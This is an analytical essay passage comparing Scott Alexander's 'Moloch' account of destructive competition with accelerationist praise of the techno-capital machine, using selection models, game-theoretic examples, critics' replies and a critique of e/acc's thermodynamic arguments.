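# Moloch and the Techno-Capital Machine: Two Valuations of Competition

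## The two camps and the process they describe

"Moloch" and the "techno-capital machine" are two names for competition that no one steers. Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) uses "Moloch" for competition that forces everyone to give up a shared value for an advantage that then cancels out. The techno-capital machine is the accelerationist name for markets and technology feeding each other's growth. Its best-known admirers today belong to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement begun in 2022 that wants technology and markets, especially AI, to advance faster and with little central control. Alexander expects unchecked competition to destroy nearly everything people care about, while accelerationists expect it to produce more intelligence, growth and abundance. The agreement claim, that both camps describe the same process and differ only in how they value its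 outcome, is harder to test than it looks.

### A safety pledge and its readers

A decision at the AI company Anthropic is an example of this process. From September 2023, its published policy was to pause the development and deployment of its models if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. On 24 February 2026, it issued a new version without that pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that the danger from AI depends on what all developers do, and that if one paused while the rest went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

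The case is less clear-cut than the headlines suggest. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards, and that the old policy already had an escape clause in case competitors did not meet similar standards. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It gave up a promise about its future conduct because of what it expected its rivals to do. It still promises, for instance, to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, and to match its competitors' safety measures if all of them can show strong ones.

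Observers who accept this account still judge it differently. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz sees a company "basically giving up on hard commitments", although he gives it credit for admitting this. Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think the risk reports it now promises to publish are worth having. Neither view is accelerationist, unlike that of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), more than two years before the decision, that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He was not discussing Anthropic, but by his standard the pledge to pause was itself the danger, and the rivalry that made the company drop it did some good.

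### The terms

Competitive optimization is a process in which others copy, fund or keep the rivals that compete successfully, so the traits that help them win spread without anyone choosing the result. The rivals can be almost anything. Alexander's examples include cancer cells, garment makers and governments that cut taxes to attract business. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, by the founders of e/acc, begins with self-replicating matter and works up to corporations and states.

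Fitness is how fast a type grows relative to its rivals. If x is a type's share of the population, f its growth rate and m the population's average growth rate, then the share changes at the rate x(f − m). Small differences in growth rate add up over time. Suppose two kinds of firm start at the same size, and one grows by 10 percent a year and the other by 5. After fifty years the faster kind is about ten times as large and holds about 91 percent of their joint market. The calculation is the same whether the faster firms made a better product or saved money by emptying their waste into a river.

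The slower firms in this example have grown to more than eleven times their original size. Every type can therefore grow while one nearly disappears as a share of the whole. The slower type has to shrink in absolute terms only when room or resources run out.

Some competition is a multipolar trap, in which many independent competitors each act sensibly but all end up worse off, and none can escape alone. In *Moloch*, a short entry on the AI Alignment Forum, Ruby and Ravid give the example of scientists who spend more and more time on grant applications to keep up with colleagues who do the same. The extra hours don't increase the total amount of grant money, but a scientist who stops applying loses out to those who continue. Game theorists would call this a bad Nash equilibrium, a state that is bad for everyone but in which no participant can do better by changing course alone.

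Whether competition harms or helps people depends a good deal on coupling, the degree to which a competitor must serve people's wants in order to win. Andreessen quotes Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker, not to their benevolence. The coupling here is tight because a baker whose bread is bad loses customers who can taste the difference. If bakers find a cheap additive that harms people slowly and that no one can detect, the coupling loosens, and those who use it gain an advantage over those who don't. Alexander also accepts that competition can serve people. He writes that one wins at capitalism partly by satisfying customers, and that this is among civilization's greatest advances, but this leaves open how long the coupling will last.

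The last term, the orthogonality thesis, comes from the theory of artificial intelligence. It is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The usual example is a machine far more intelligent than any human whose only goal is to make paper clips. If the thesis is true, a process that reliably produces more intelligence won't necessarily produce kinder or wiser aims. There would be much less reason to worry about who or what wins if the thesis were false, because more intelligence might then bring better aims.

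### Describing a process and judging it

A claim about how a process runs differs from a claim about whether its result is good. One person can even judge the same result in two ways. Alexander recalls looking at the lights from the top of a tall building in Las Vegas and thinking both "It is glorious that we can create something like this" and that it was shameful that we did.

The founders of e/acc move freely between description and judgment. They argue from thermodynamics that the universe favors forms of matter that capture more energy, and they announce that the movement aims to follow the "will of the universe". A reader who commented under the *Notes* objected to this step by imagining a doctor who declines to treat your mother's cancer because her death is the will of the universe, and who then spends the visit explaining how the nitrogen in her body will feed other living things.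 The doctor may be right about the chemistry, but that gives no reason to let her die. The objection shows that the founders need a further premise about what is worth wanting, which a critic can reject while accepting the science. It does not show that the physics is wrong or that growth is bad.

Forecasts complicate the division. "Competition will leave most people poor" and "competition will make everyone rich" are both predictions, and events could prove either wrong, even though the first sounds like a complaint and the second like praise. Two people who disagree in this way disagree about facts, even if their values also differ. A good part of the quarrel between the camps is over predictions like these.

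### How the camps formed

In the Bible, Moloch is a god said to have demanded the sacrifice of children. In the second part of Allen Ginsberg's 1955 poem *Howl*, Moloch stands for prisons, factories, money and war. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* counts 39 uses of the word there and traces it from the poem to Alexander's essay of 30 July 2014. Alexander read the poem as an answer to the question of who keeps things the way they are if everyone hates them. His own answer was that nobody does. He gave the system a demon's name to emphasize how little it resembles an agent with a plan. By October 2025 the name had appeared in the title of a technical paper, Batu El and James Zou's *Moloch's Bargain*, on language models that compete for audiences.

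The accelerationist position is older than the essay. Nick Land, a philosopher then at the University of Warwick, gave a talk called "Meltdown" in 1994. Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* recounts that the talk began with an Earth "captured by a technocapital singularity". According to Epoch Magazine, Land meant a point at which markets, intelligence and machinery become so tightly bound together that capitalism seems to run by itself, as an inhuman circuit. Land later used the name Gnon, from "Nature and Nature's God", for the impersonal order that rewards what works and punishes what does not.

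A Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism in May 2022, in a post he later admitted was partly a joke. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that he was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The founders set out their principles in the *Notes* in July 2022, and on 16 October 2023 Andreessen published his manifesto, in which he credits the phrase "techno-capital machine" to Land. Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* mentions that Andreessen also lists Land as a "patron saint" of his thinking.

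Alexander was arguing with the accelerationist Land in 2014, eight years before e/acc existed. The founders of e/acc later wrote against "AGI alarmists" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system as capable as people across the board) and mentioned neither Alexander nor Moloch. Comparing the essay with the *Notes* or the manifesto therefore means reconstructing a debate that their writers did not hold with each other in those texts.

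Neither camp has a formal membership. Alexander's includes readers of the forum LessWrong, many people who work on AI safety, and many effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Not all of them share his gloom. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander assumes people are entirely selfish, and that relaxing this assumption even slightly, from 100 percent to 95, leaves room for niceness to win. Alexander relies on the economist Robin Hanson for one of his two worst futures, a contest among copied and edited human minds, but Hanson does not regard it as a nightmare.

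The accelerationists are at least as mixed. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* lists Andreessen, Garry Tan (the president of the startup incubator Y Combinator), and several other founders and investors as sympathizers. It also cites an informal poll in which e/acc supporters split about evenly between left and right. Jezos and his co-founder Bayeslord have said they support work on aligning AI with human welfare, as long as that work is not guided by fear. Studio Dirt counted at least seven forks or sub-labels of the movement. Tan describes himself as a moderate Democrat who wants as much human abundance as possible. The blogger behind Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), an accelerationist from an earlier generation, replied that e/acc had been "a centrist accelerationism" from the start.

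The most important difference here between Andreessen and the founders of e/acc is over human beings. Andreessen calls the techno-capital machine perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is". The founders write that they have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and some of them call themselves post-humanists. A future run by thriving machines, with few or no people, would fail by Andreessen's stated standard but might succeed by theirs.

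### Two forms of the agreement claim

The strong form of the agreement claim is that the two camps describe competition identically but value it in opposite ways. If so, removing the praise and blame from Alexander's essay and the accelerationist texts should leave the same account of who competes, what winning requires and where the competition ends.

Similar language is poor evidence that the two camps describe the same process. Alexander compares capitalism to evolution, and Andreessen calls the market an "evolutionary, adaptive system", but people with very different expectations can share a metaphor. It is stronger evidence when a writer in one camp accepts the other's forecast and rejects only its verdict, as Hanson does with Alexander's contest of copied minds. A thought experiment can also help. If both sides were given the same full description of a future, including what has become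 of human beings, and still disagreed about whether it was good, their disagreement would be about values.

The strong form fails if the camps disagree on a question of fact that matters to their arguments. One such question is whether firms will still need human customers and workers once machines can do the work. Another is whether competition would favor conscious minds or eliminate them. If an accelerationist would change sides on learning that profit was about to stop depending on what humans want, then that person disagreed with Alexander about a prediction, and the strong form is wrong about at least that person.

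The weak form is only that the two camps' descriptions overlap and that some of their values are opposed. That is almost trivial, because any two people who believe in natural selection overlap to that extent. To be worth testing, it has to mean that both arguments depend on the shared part of the description, and that some conflict of values would remain after every factual dispute was settled.

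Two findings would count against the claim that the two camps agree about the process and differ in their values. The first would be that they describe different parts of economic life. Alexander is mostly concerned with contests whose gains cancel out, whereas Andreessen writes about exchanges that leave both parties better off and calls markets "positive sum, not zero sum". If each has picked the part that suits his argument, they share less of a description than it seems. The second would be that their values are much the same. Émile Torres, a critic of both movements, argues in Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that on a five-foot map of ideologies accelerationism and effective altruism would lie about an inch apart, and that their most significant difference is over how much existential risk advanced AI poses. Torres is writing about effective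 altruists and not Alexander's readers as such, though the two groups overlap heavily. If Torres is right, the camps largely share their values and disagree about their forecasts, which is nearly the reverse of the agreement claim.

Views vary within each camp, which affects both forms of the agreement claim. Alexander and Land might agree on where competition leads but disagree on whether to welcome it, while Alexander and Andreessen want similar things for people but disagree about whether competition will provide them. Evidence for or against the claim therefore has to concern particular people and what they wrote.

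## How the Moloch argument works

Alexander gives fourteen examples of people, animals and institutions stuck in situations that hardly any of them would choose. He thinks the same thing has happened in each. Members of a group are competing for something, and they discover they can compete better by giving up something else they value. Those who make the trade pull ahead, and the rest must make it too or lose out. Once everyone has made it, their relative positions are about the same as before, but they have all lost what they gave up.

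### Rats and fish farmers

In the plainest example, rats land on an island full of food. At first they have time to lounge about and make art. But each has a dozen young, and within a few generations the population reaches ten thousand, the most the island can feed, so some of every generation must die. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food. Slightly fewer of its members die in each generation, until no rat makes art. Alexander expects a sect to die out in the same way if it limits itself to two young per couple, or if it rations the island's nuts after rat scientists warn of a shortage.

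According to *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, serious biologists before 1966 could still believe that predators restrain their own breeding so as not to exhaust their prey. Predators that did this would have the same problem as the abstaining sects on the island, because they would leave fewer young than predators that didn't.

The story depends on three conditions. Art has to take time that could go into finding food, young rats have to take after their parents, and the food one rat gains by giving up art has to be food another rat loses. The last condition holds because the island feeds ten thousand rats however hard they search, so an extra hour of searching takes food from another rat without adding any. If harder work produced more food, the rats would still lose their art, but they would have more food in return.

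Alexander gives another example of the trap, taken from his earlier essay against libertarianism. A thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month. If all the farmers run one, each earns $700. A farmer who then switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own waste, so he earns $999 while the others earn $699. Every farmer has the same incentive, and if they all switch off their filters, they all earn nothing again.

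The farmers would all welcome a rule that kept the filters running, but the rats at the end of the other story may not miss art at all, because the rats that loved it left no descendants. An agreement can help competitors only while they still share the value they are losing. Once a population no longer cares, the loss is a loss only by its ancestors' standards. Alexander treats both cases as Moloch, but when he asks who keeps things as they are if everyone hates them, the question fits the farmers much better than the rats.

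In four of the fourteen examples (education, science, corporate welfare and the US Congress), competition is too weak to reduce anyone to subsistence, but it causes lasting waste. Each member of Congress, for example, does well by pleasing one district at the expense of the country. Alexander cites figures showing that 9 percent of Americans liked Congress, while 62 percent of those who knew who represented them approved of their own representative.

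### The arithmetic of losing art

A simple selection model shows how fast the rats lose their art and what would preserve it. Suppose that making art lowers a rat's fitness by 5 percent, so that artists raise 95 surviving young for every 100 raised by the same number of non-artists. Suppose also that young rats always copy their parents and that artists start out as 99 percent of the population. The ratio of artists to non-artists then starts at 99 to 1 and is multiplied by 0.95 each generation, so after t generations it is 99 × 0.95^t.

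| Generation | Artists' share of the population |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 10 | 98.3% |
| 50 | 88.4% |
| 90 | 49.5% |
| 150 | 4.3% |
| 179 | 1.0% |

For artists to fall to 1 percent, the odds must drop from 99:1 to 1:99, a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801. Dividing the logarithm of 9,801 by the logarithm of 1/0.95 gives about 179 generations. Early on, a rat who compared its generation with one ten generations back would hardly notice a change. The size of the fitness loss affects only how long the fall takes. With a 1 percent loss, it would take about 914 generations, and with a 20 percent loss, about 41.

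A small intervention stops the loss. If the artists receive a subsidy worth 5 percent of a non-artist's fitness, both types have a fitness of 1 and the odds stay at 99 to 1 indefinitely. A punishment that lowers non-artists' fitness by 5 percent has the same effect, since both types are then at 0.95. The intervention must cover the whole gap, however. A subsidy of 5 percent of the artists' own, lower fitness would bring them only to 0.9975, and art would still dwindle to 1 percent after about 3,670 generations.

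Someone has to provide the subsidy or the punishment, however. At the start there are 99 artists for every non-artist, so punishing the non-artist takes little from each artist, but subsidizing all the artists would take almost five times everything the non-artist has. Late in the process there are 99 non-artists for every artist, and they could support that artist by giving up about 0.05 percent each, if they wanted to. Punishing also takes time that a rat could spend on food. If this lowers its fitness by 1 percent, artists who punish lose ground to artists who leave it to others, and punishing dies out in the same way as the art.

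One way around this is to punish those who fail to punish. Alexander describes an imaginary country where citizens must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who refuses, objects, or fails to enforce the rules. Everyone hates the system, but it lasts. The method that could preserve art on the island can therefore preserve almost any practice, good or bad.

Art may also increase a rat's fitness. Suppose that rats who paint are 5 percent less likely to survive but find 10 percent more mates. Their relative fitness is then 0.95 × 1.10, or 1.045, and artists who start at 1 percent of the population reach 99 percent in about 209 generations. Much of what people value, such as love for their children, may have spread in a similar way. On this view, competition produced many of the values that Alexander fears it will destroy, which corrects the picture of values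 as luxuries that competition only erodes. But those values still aren't safe, because the rats keep their art only while mates go on preferring it and no rat finds a way to impress them with less risk to its survival.

The argument also depends on the assumption that young rats copy their parents. If 1 percent of the non-artists' young take up art anyway in each generation, art settles at 20 percent of the population instead of disappearing, because at that level the new recruits exactly offset the artists' lower fitness. If 5 percent take it up, the artists win.

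Alexander gives a human case in which copying fails: the Quiverfull movement, made up of very religious Christians who have as many children as possible. The movement calculates that if its families have eight children and other families have two, it can grow from 2 percent of the population to half in three generations. But according to an article from the movement itself, 80 percent of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate, a family with eight children keeps an average of only 1.6 of them in the movement, fewer than the two needed to replace the parents.

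### What holds competition back

Alexander gives four reasons why life has not fallen to subsistence. One is excess resources. When a whale carcass sinks to the ocean floor, the first animals to reach it have more food than they can eat, until others arrive and breed and the surplus runs out. He thinks humanity is living on something like a whale carcass now. While resources are abundant, people can spend time on music or philosophy without losing everything to rivals who don't.

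Physical limits also protect people. A slave owner who denies his slaves food or sleep to save money soon gets less work from them. Alexander draws on the historian John Moes, who wrote that ancient slaves often received wages and could buy their freedom because this was more profitable than whipping them, and that slavery in the American South was probably inefficient. José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, objects that the economic historian Robert Fogel found Southern slavery efficient, and that most scholars now agree with Fogel. This corrects Alexander's history but doesn't make his argument less worrying, because if brutal slavery was profitable, physical limits protected people even less than he supposed.

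The third restraint is that many competitions reward serving people. Alexander's example is a coffee plantation in Ethiopia that is competing with others to survive. Even if its owner doesn't care about his customers or workers, he can't let the coffee get too bad, or Americans will stop buying it, and he can't treat the workers too badly, or they will go elsewhere.

This restraint lasts only as long as the coupling does, and Alexander describes several ways it can fail. The plantations might discover a pesticide that raises their yields and makes customers sick without the customers knowing why. A baby boom might leave five workers competing for each job, which would let the owner cut wages. Someone might invent a robot that picks coffee better and more cheaply than a person, so that the owner no longer needs the workers. Some values never had any protection, such as the survival of a rare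 bird that lives on the land but doesn't matter to the customers or the workers. In all of these cases, even an owner who is no greedier than before has to do what his rivals do, or they will replace him.

Elections work in a similar way. Politicians must satisfy voters, but only in ways that affect votes. Alexander believes shorter prison terms would be good policy, yet a politician who supports them takes the blame if one released prisoner kills someone.

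The last restraint is coordination, by which he means agreements and some way to enforce them. Governments are the main example, but he also counts religions, guilds, friendships and students who shun a classmate for cheating. Coordination is the only one of the four restraints he calls a good reason for things not to get worse. But the people who run these institutions also compete for jobs and status, so the institutions can fall into traps of their own.

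### Why technology weakens the restraints

A trap begins when an opportunity arises to trade a value for an advantage. Technology creates new opportunities of this kind, so Alexander infers that it will tend to make traps worse. He goes through the restraints in turn.

Physical limits are the easiest case. Stimulant drugs reduce the need for sleep, tracking devices make it harder for a slave to escape, and a robot needs neither food nor rest. Human reproduction is slow because a pregnancy lasts nine months and a child needs many years of care, but minds that run on computers could copy themselves as fast as hardware became available. They would also use up any excess resources, since their population could double in minutes.

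The argument about customers and workers extends the coffee robot example. As machines become able to do more people's jobs, those people lose their value as employees and, without wages, as customers too. Alexander allows that a few owners of robots might do well and that a very generous welfare system would help the rest. He also expects persuasion techniques to improve faster than voters' resistance to them, so that winning elections depends less and less on governing well.

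He is less sure about coordination. The internet helps people find one another and organize, but it also lets them trade in ways no government can trace or stop, and he thinks we may regret this after a disaster involving biological or nuclear weapons. If someone builds a superintelligence, it will hold more power than everyone else combined, and no one will be able to enforce an agreement against it. His account of coordination is the least complete part of the argument, because he describes technologies that help it and others that hinder it but gives no way to weigh them against each other before superintelligence arrives.

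If nothing changes the course of events, Alexander expects one of two endings. In the first, which he takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a superintelligence pursues some arbitrary goal, such as making paper clips, and uses up everything else. Little competition remains by then, because one competitor has won for good. In the second, which he takes from Hanson, emulated (copied) human minds compete and can edit themselves to remove whatever slows them down. They might remove the wish for art or love, and finally consciousness, leaving what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "a Disneyland with no children". The only way out Alexander sees is a gardener, a power strong enough to end the competition and willing to protect human values.

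The paper-clip ending requires a machine whose makers got its goals wrong. This could happen to a single developer with no rivals, although rivalry might make the developer more careless. The emulation ending follows much more directly from the rat example, in which competition wears away values. Evidence that competition has this effect therefore supports the forecast about emulated minds more strongly than the forecast about a lone superintelligence.

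### Hanson's dream time

Alexander calls the present "the dream time", a phrase from Robin Hanson's *This is the Dream Time* (2009). Hanson argues that average wealth has risen only because income has lately grown faster than population, and that this can't continue forever. If income doubled once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, while our galaxy contains only about 10^70 atoms. Some groups, such as the Hutterites, have many more children than their neighbors. Unless strong central controls prevent it, Hanson expects the population of such groups to grow faster than the economy until most people live near subsistence.

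The calculation is strong evidence that growth must eventually slow. It doesn't show that population will catch up. That depends on fast-growing groups keeping their children as members, and the Quiverfull figures suggest how hard that can be. Hanson would answer that a million years is plenty of time for some group to find a way of life that its children don't leave.

Hanson and Alexander also mean different things by the dream time. Alexander sees it as a lucky interval in which art, philosophy and love are safe, while Hanson sees it as an age of delusion, in which people are rich enough to act on false beliefs and on values that don't help them survive or reproduce. They differ partly in their values and partly in what they expect to happen. Hanson thinks our descendants will be poor and clear-headed, much like our foraging ancestors, and "basically happy", whereas Alexander fears that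 there may be no one left to enjoy anything.

The economist Bryan Caplan disputes how bad this would be for those who don't join the race. In his reply to Hanson, *Good News About Subsistence* (Econlib, 2009), he advises worried parents to have fewer children and put the money they save into a trust that owns land and other assets, which population growth will make more valuable. Caplan grants that these families will become a small fraction of humanity, but their numbers need not fall as long as they replace themselves.

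Caplan's families are like rats that own part of the island. In the model, the artists died out because every rat had to compete for the same food. Artists with a secure share of the food could go on painting while the others multiplied around them. This depends on whether the majority will respect the property of a shrinking and increasingly rich minority. Hanson (2008), in a paper about colonists spreading through space, gives some reason for hope. In his model, even a moderately developed settlement can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need to take it over. But he adds that attackers might have enough resources for weapons that can destroy a settlement from a distance.

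### People who are not entirely selfish

Ricón argues more generally that Alexander treats people too much like cells or genes. In the country of the electric shocks, he writes, someone at a family dinner would sooner or later say that the system is absurd. Relatives don't expect to kill one another, so they would agree, then talk to their friends one at a time until the system collapsed. This is plausible where people trust their families and the authorities have few informers, but less so where a single betrayal is fatal. A reader of Ricón's post objected to his view that fear alone can't keep such a system stable.

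The fish farms allow a rough test of Ricón's claim that niceness can win if people are only 95 percent selfish. Suppose a farmer counts each dollar another farmer loses as a loss of 5 cents to himself. Switching off his filter saves him $300 a month. It costs him $1 directly and costs the other 999 farmers $999 in total, which he counts as about $50. He still comes out ahead by switching it off, so a little kindness isn't always enough by itself. He would keep the filter running if he counted each dollar the others lose as about 30 cents, or if the filter cost less than about $51 a month. Ricón doesn't define his percentage this way, however.

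Ricón points out that most dilemmas in ordinary life recur between the same people, which can make cooperation the better choice even for selfish ones. Suppose all the farmers promise to switch off their filters for good as soon as anyone cheats. A cheat earns $999 for one month and nothing afterward, while an honest farmer earns $700 every month. Honesty is better for any farmer who values next month's income at more than about 30 percent of this month's, and nearly everyone is that patient. But the threat may fail, because each cheat costs every other farmer only a dollar, so the others may not notice him or may decide that one cheat is no reason to ruin the lake.

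Ricón proposes a contract for the fish farms that becomes binding only if all thousand farmers sign it, and that a court then enforces. No one can sign up and then cheat without paying a fine, and no one gains by waiting for the others to sign. Ricón admits that one stubborn farmer could still refuse to sign unless the rest paid him, and he leaves it to the courts to decide who had the right to pollute in the first place. The contract would work even among completely selfish farmers, so it doesn't depend on the missing 5 percent. It is also coordination in Alexander's sense, an agreement with a way to enforce it. Ricón and Alexander disagree mainly about how much coordination people can manage without a central power.

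Another of Ricón's arguments bears more directly on the selection model. He says evolution is blind, whereas people who run companies can see trouble coming, learn from distant firms and change course before they fail. He cites research that found no race to the bottom in pollution control, although he accepts some evidence of one in labor regulation. Human foresight weakens the comparison with rats, but it doesn't remove the problem in the fish farms, where every farmer can see exactly what will happen.

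Alexander could also reply that kindness is subject to selection. A farmer who keeps his filter on while others cheat earns $300 a month less than they do, and if less profitable farms go bankrupt, the kind farmers go out of business first. Kindness lasts if others reward it or punish its absence, or if competition is too weak to bankrupt anyone.

### How much of the world is perfectly competitive

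Zvi Mowshowitz disputes this last point. In *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), he argues that people who despair about competition usually have perfect competition in mind, even if they don't realize it. Under perfect competition, many sellers offer an identical product, anyone can enter or leave the market, and everyone has full information, so the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit. A seller then has nothing left over for better wages or cleaner water, and must do whatever is cheapest.

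Real competition is rarely like this, and Mowshowitz goes through Alexander's examples to show that many of the outcomes they describe have not happened. Coffee drinkers are not regularly poisoned. Most employers pay more than the minimum wage, most military budgets stay at a reasonable share of the economy, and local governments pass plenty of rules that businesses dislike. Scientists have begun to challenge their own poor statistical methods. He makes an exception for Congress and a partial one for education.

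In his follow-up, *Perfect Competition*, Mowshowitz argues that perfect competition would destroy everything of value except what people compete over. Since much of value remains, he concludes that competition is imperfect. Farmers' markets are a standard textbook example of nearly perfect competition, but he had already used them as his most detailed example of how imperfect competition is. The next post in the series covers several ordinary markets, starting with food.

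Mowshowitz accepts that some markets come close to perfect competition and that a few are even worse. Companies may pour money into a new business because each hopes to dominate it later, then find it too costly to leave. He calls this "super-perfect competition" and gives ride-hailing companies as an example. Sellers make steady losses in such a market, whereas under perfect competition they make no profit. He also thinks that expecting ruthless competition can bring it about, because people who are sure their rivals will sacrifice everything do so first. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge for a situation that the company admitted had not yet arisen could be a mild case of this.

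He argues that competition stays imperfect because conditions keep changing. If a society or company wears its members down until they stop raising children or maintaining what they depend on, the next shock destroys it and a less exhausted one takes its place. *Moloch and multi-level selection* summarizes him as saying that uncertainty and change mean there are no truly optimal decisions and no static equilibria. In the rat model, the non-artists' advantage stayed at 5 percent for 179 generations. If it were 5 percent in some generations and minus 5 percent in an equal number of others, art would hardly decline.

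Alexander came close to this view in a later essay, *Studies on Slack* (2020). He imagines animals that could evolve an eye only in three separate steps, each adding a part that requires 1 percent more food and is useless without the other two. Under total competition, an animal with one part loses to an animal with none, so eyes never develop. A species adapts best somewhere between total competition and no competition, because it needs some freedom to keep traits that aren't useful yet. This weakens the idea that the harshest competitor always wins. It is less reassuring about human values, because the eye eventually survives by being useful, and art or love might never be useful in that way.

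### Alexander's answer

Alexander can accept nearly everything on Mowshowitz's list. His essay already gives reasons why the traps have not closed, and most of what Ricón and Mowshowitz describe falls under one of them. Courts and contracts are forms of coordination. Coffee is safe because customers would stop buying poisonous coffee and governments would ban it. Companies can afford to pay more than they must because resources are abundant. Alexander argued that technology may remove these restraints, and a list of traps that have not closed yet can't refute that.

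Both critics concede a good deal here. Ricón divides the problems Alexander describes into those that someone knows how to solve and those that no one does, and puts emulated minds and superintelligence in the second group. Mowshowitz grants that humanity's record of holding Moloch off "won't cut it against an AGI". In *Perfect Competition* he adds that a very advanced and unchanging future might lack the shocks that break up bad systems, which he calls "a huge problem". So the objections count heavily against the view many readers took from the essay, that competition is ruining everything now, but much less against the essay's forecast.

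If good outcomes so far only show that the restraints still hold, then two centuries of rising wages and safer food can't count against Alexander, but he needs other evidence that the restraints are weakening. His essay offers plausible mechanisms but no measurements. The mechanisms also leave out cases where technology has strengthened a restraint. Ricón points out that the Industrial Revolution freed people from the trap that the rats are in. Birth rates in rich countries then fell below two children per woman, so population growth stopped using up the gains, which the story of the island gives no reason to expect.

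## How the techno-capital argument works

Ricón and Mowshowitz argue only that competition does less damage than Alexander fears. Accelerationists think it does so much good that people should speed it up. They make two different arguments for this in similar vocabulary. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the founders of e/acc argue from physics to free markets. Andreessen's argument starts from economics and barely depends on the physics.

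The founders hold that matter with a supply of free energy (energy that can do work) rearranges itself to capture more of that energy and turn it into entropy, which rises as energy spreads out. Matter that copies itself does well because two copies burn more energy than one, and evolution is a special case of this tendency. Intelligence works faster than evolution, because an animal that notices patterns can learn to find food, while a better instinct takes many generations to evolve. People form "meta-organisms" such as companies and states, which compete for resources, and those useful to civilization typically get them. Because capitalism keeps reallocating resources in this way, the founders call it a form of intelligence. They think it works best when firms differ widely and are free to experiment, so societies should protect this variance and speed the process up.

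These steps depend on one another less than the founders suggest. Someone could reject all their claims about thermodynamics and still believe that many competing firms discover more than a planning office does. But the physics matters to the founders because it is their reason for thinking that the universe favors growth and intelligence.

### What dissipative adaptation shows

The founders take their physics from the biophysicist Jeremy England. He proposed in 2013 that groups of atoms with an outside source of energy tend to rearrange themselves so that they absorb more of it and give it off as heat. He calls this dissipative adaptation. It builds on a result that the physicist Gavin Crooks derived in the late 1990s:

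probability of a process ÷ probability of the same process in reverse = e^(Q/kT)

Here Q is the heat the process gives off, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, so kT is roughly the energy of a molecule's random thermal motion. A process that gives off 10 kT of heat is e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely to run forward as backward. The founders presumably mean this when they write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy.

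However, Crooks's result compares a process with its own reversal, while the founders' argument requires comparing different futures. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) explains that a path that absorbs work is more likely than the same path in reverse, but may be no more likely than a completely different path from the same starting point.

*Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (Perunov, Marsland and England, 2014) compares the likelihood of different outcomes. In its equation, an outcome is more likely if many arrangements of the atoms would produce it and if few high energy barriers stand in the way. It is also more likely if the system gives off a lot of heat on the way there, and if the amount of heat varies little from one run to another. Of these four factors, the founders of e/acc kept only the amount of heat.

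In one of the paper's examples, a particle sits in the middle of three valleys, with equally high hills on either side. An outside force then raises and lowers the left-hand hill and valley together, so that returning from the left is always as hard as returning from the right. The particle goes left more often as a result, and it gives off heat when it does. If the hills are 10 kT high, a jump to the left is about 148 times as likely as a jump to the right at the most favorable moment. Heat and direction are linked here because the physicists made the return trips equally hard. In other systems, much of the heat comes from cycles that return the system to its starting state, and Perunov and colleagues conclude that dissipation is "sometimes, but not always" linked to lasting change.

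Computer simulations gave the idea some support. Quanta Magazine's *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life* (2017) describes one by Jordan Horowitz and England, in which outside energy drove some of the reactions among 25 chemicals. The mixture often settled into equilibrium, but it reached rare states that drew extreme amounts of energy from its surroundings four times more often than expected. Michael Lässig, a physicist who was not involved, thought it was too early to know whether the result would generalize. Eugene Shakhnovich, who had supervised England when he was an undergraduate, called any link to biology or the origin of life "pure and shameless speculations". England told the magazine he was not claiming to know where life came from.

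Another of England's examples counts against the founders' summary of his work. In Science Focus' *The origin of life*, he describes an opera singer whose voice makes a glass resonate until it shatters. The glass absorbs a lot of energy before it breaks, but the remaining shards absorb very little. So dissipative adaptation can leave behind a structure that is worse at capturing energy than the one before it.

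### Why thermodynamics gives a direction but not a speed

Paper gives off heat when it burns, and ash and smoke practically never turn back into paper. Yet a book can stand on a shelf for centuries, because its molecules would first have to get over an energy barrier. A match can supply the energy for that, but the heat the molecules would release by burning comes too late to help.

Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, separate the two questions by writing the rate of any step as

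rate = ψ × e^(s/2)

where s is the entropy the step adds to its surroundings, in units of k, and ψ measures how easily the step happens in either direction. The backward step has the same ψ but the opposite s. Dividing one rate by the other gives e^s, so ψ cancels out and has no effect on which direction is favored. It has a large effect on how fast things happen, and therefore on which of several routes a system takes. A route with s = 10 and ψ = 1 per hour has a rate of about 148 per hour. A route with s = 2 and ψ = 1,000 per hour has a rate of about 2,718. The system takes the second route about 18 times as often, although each step along it produces only a fifth as much entropy.

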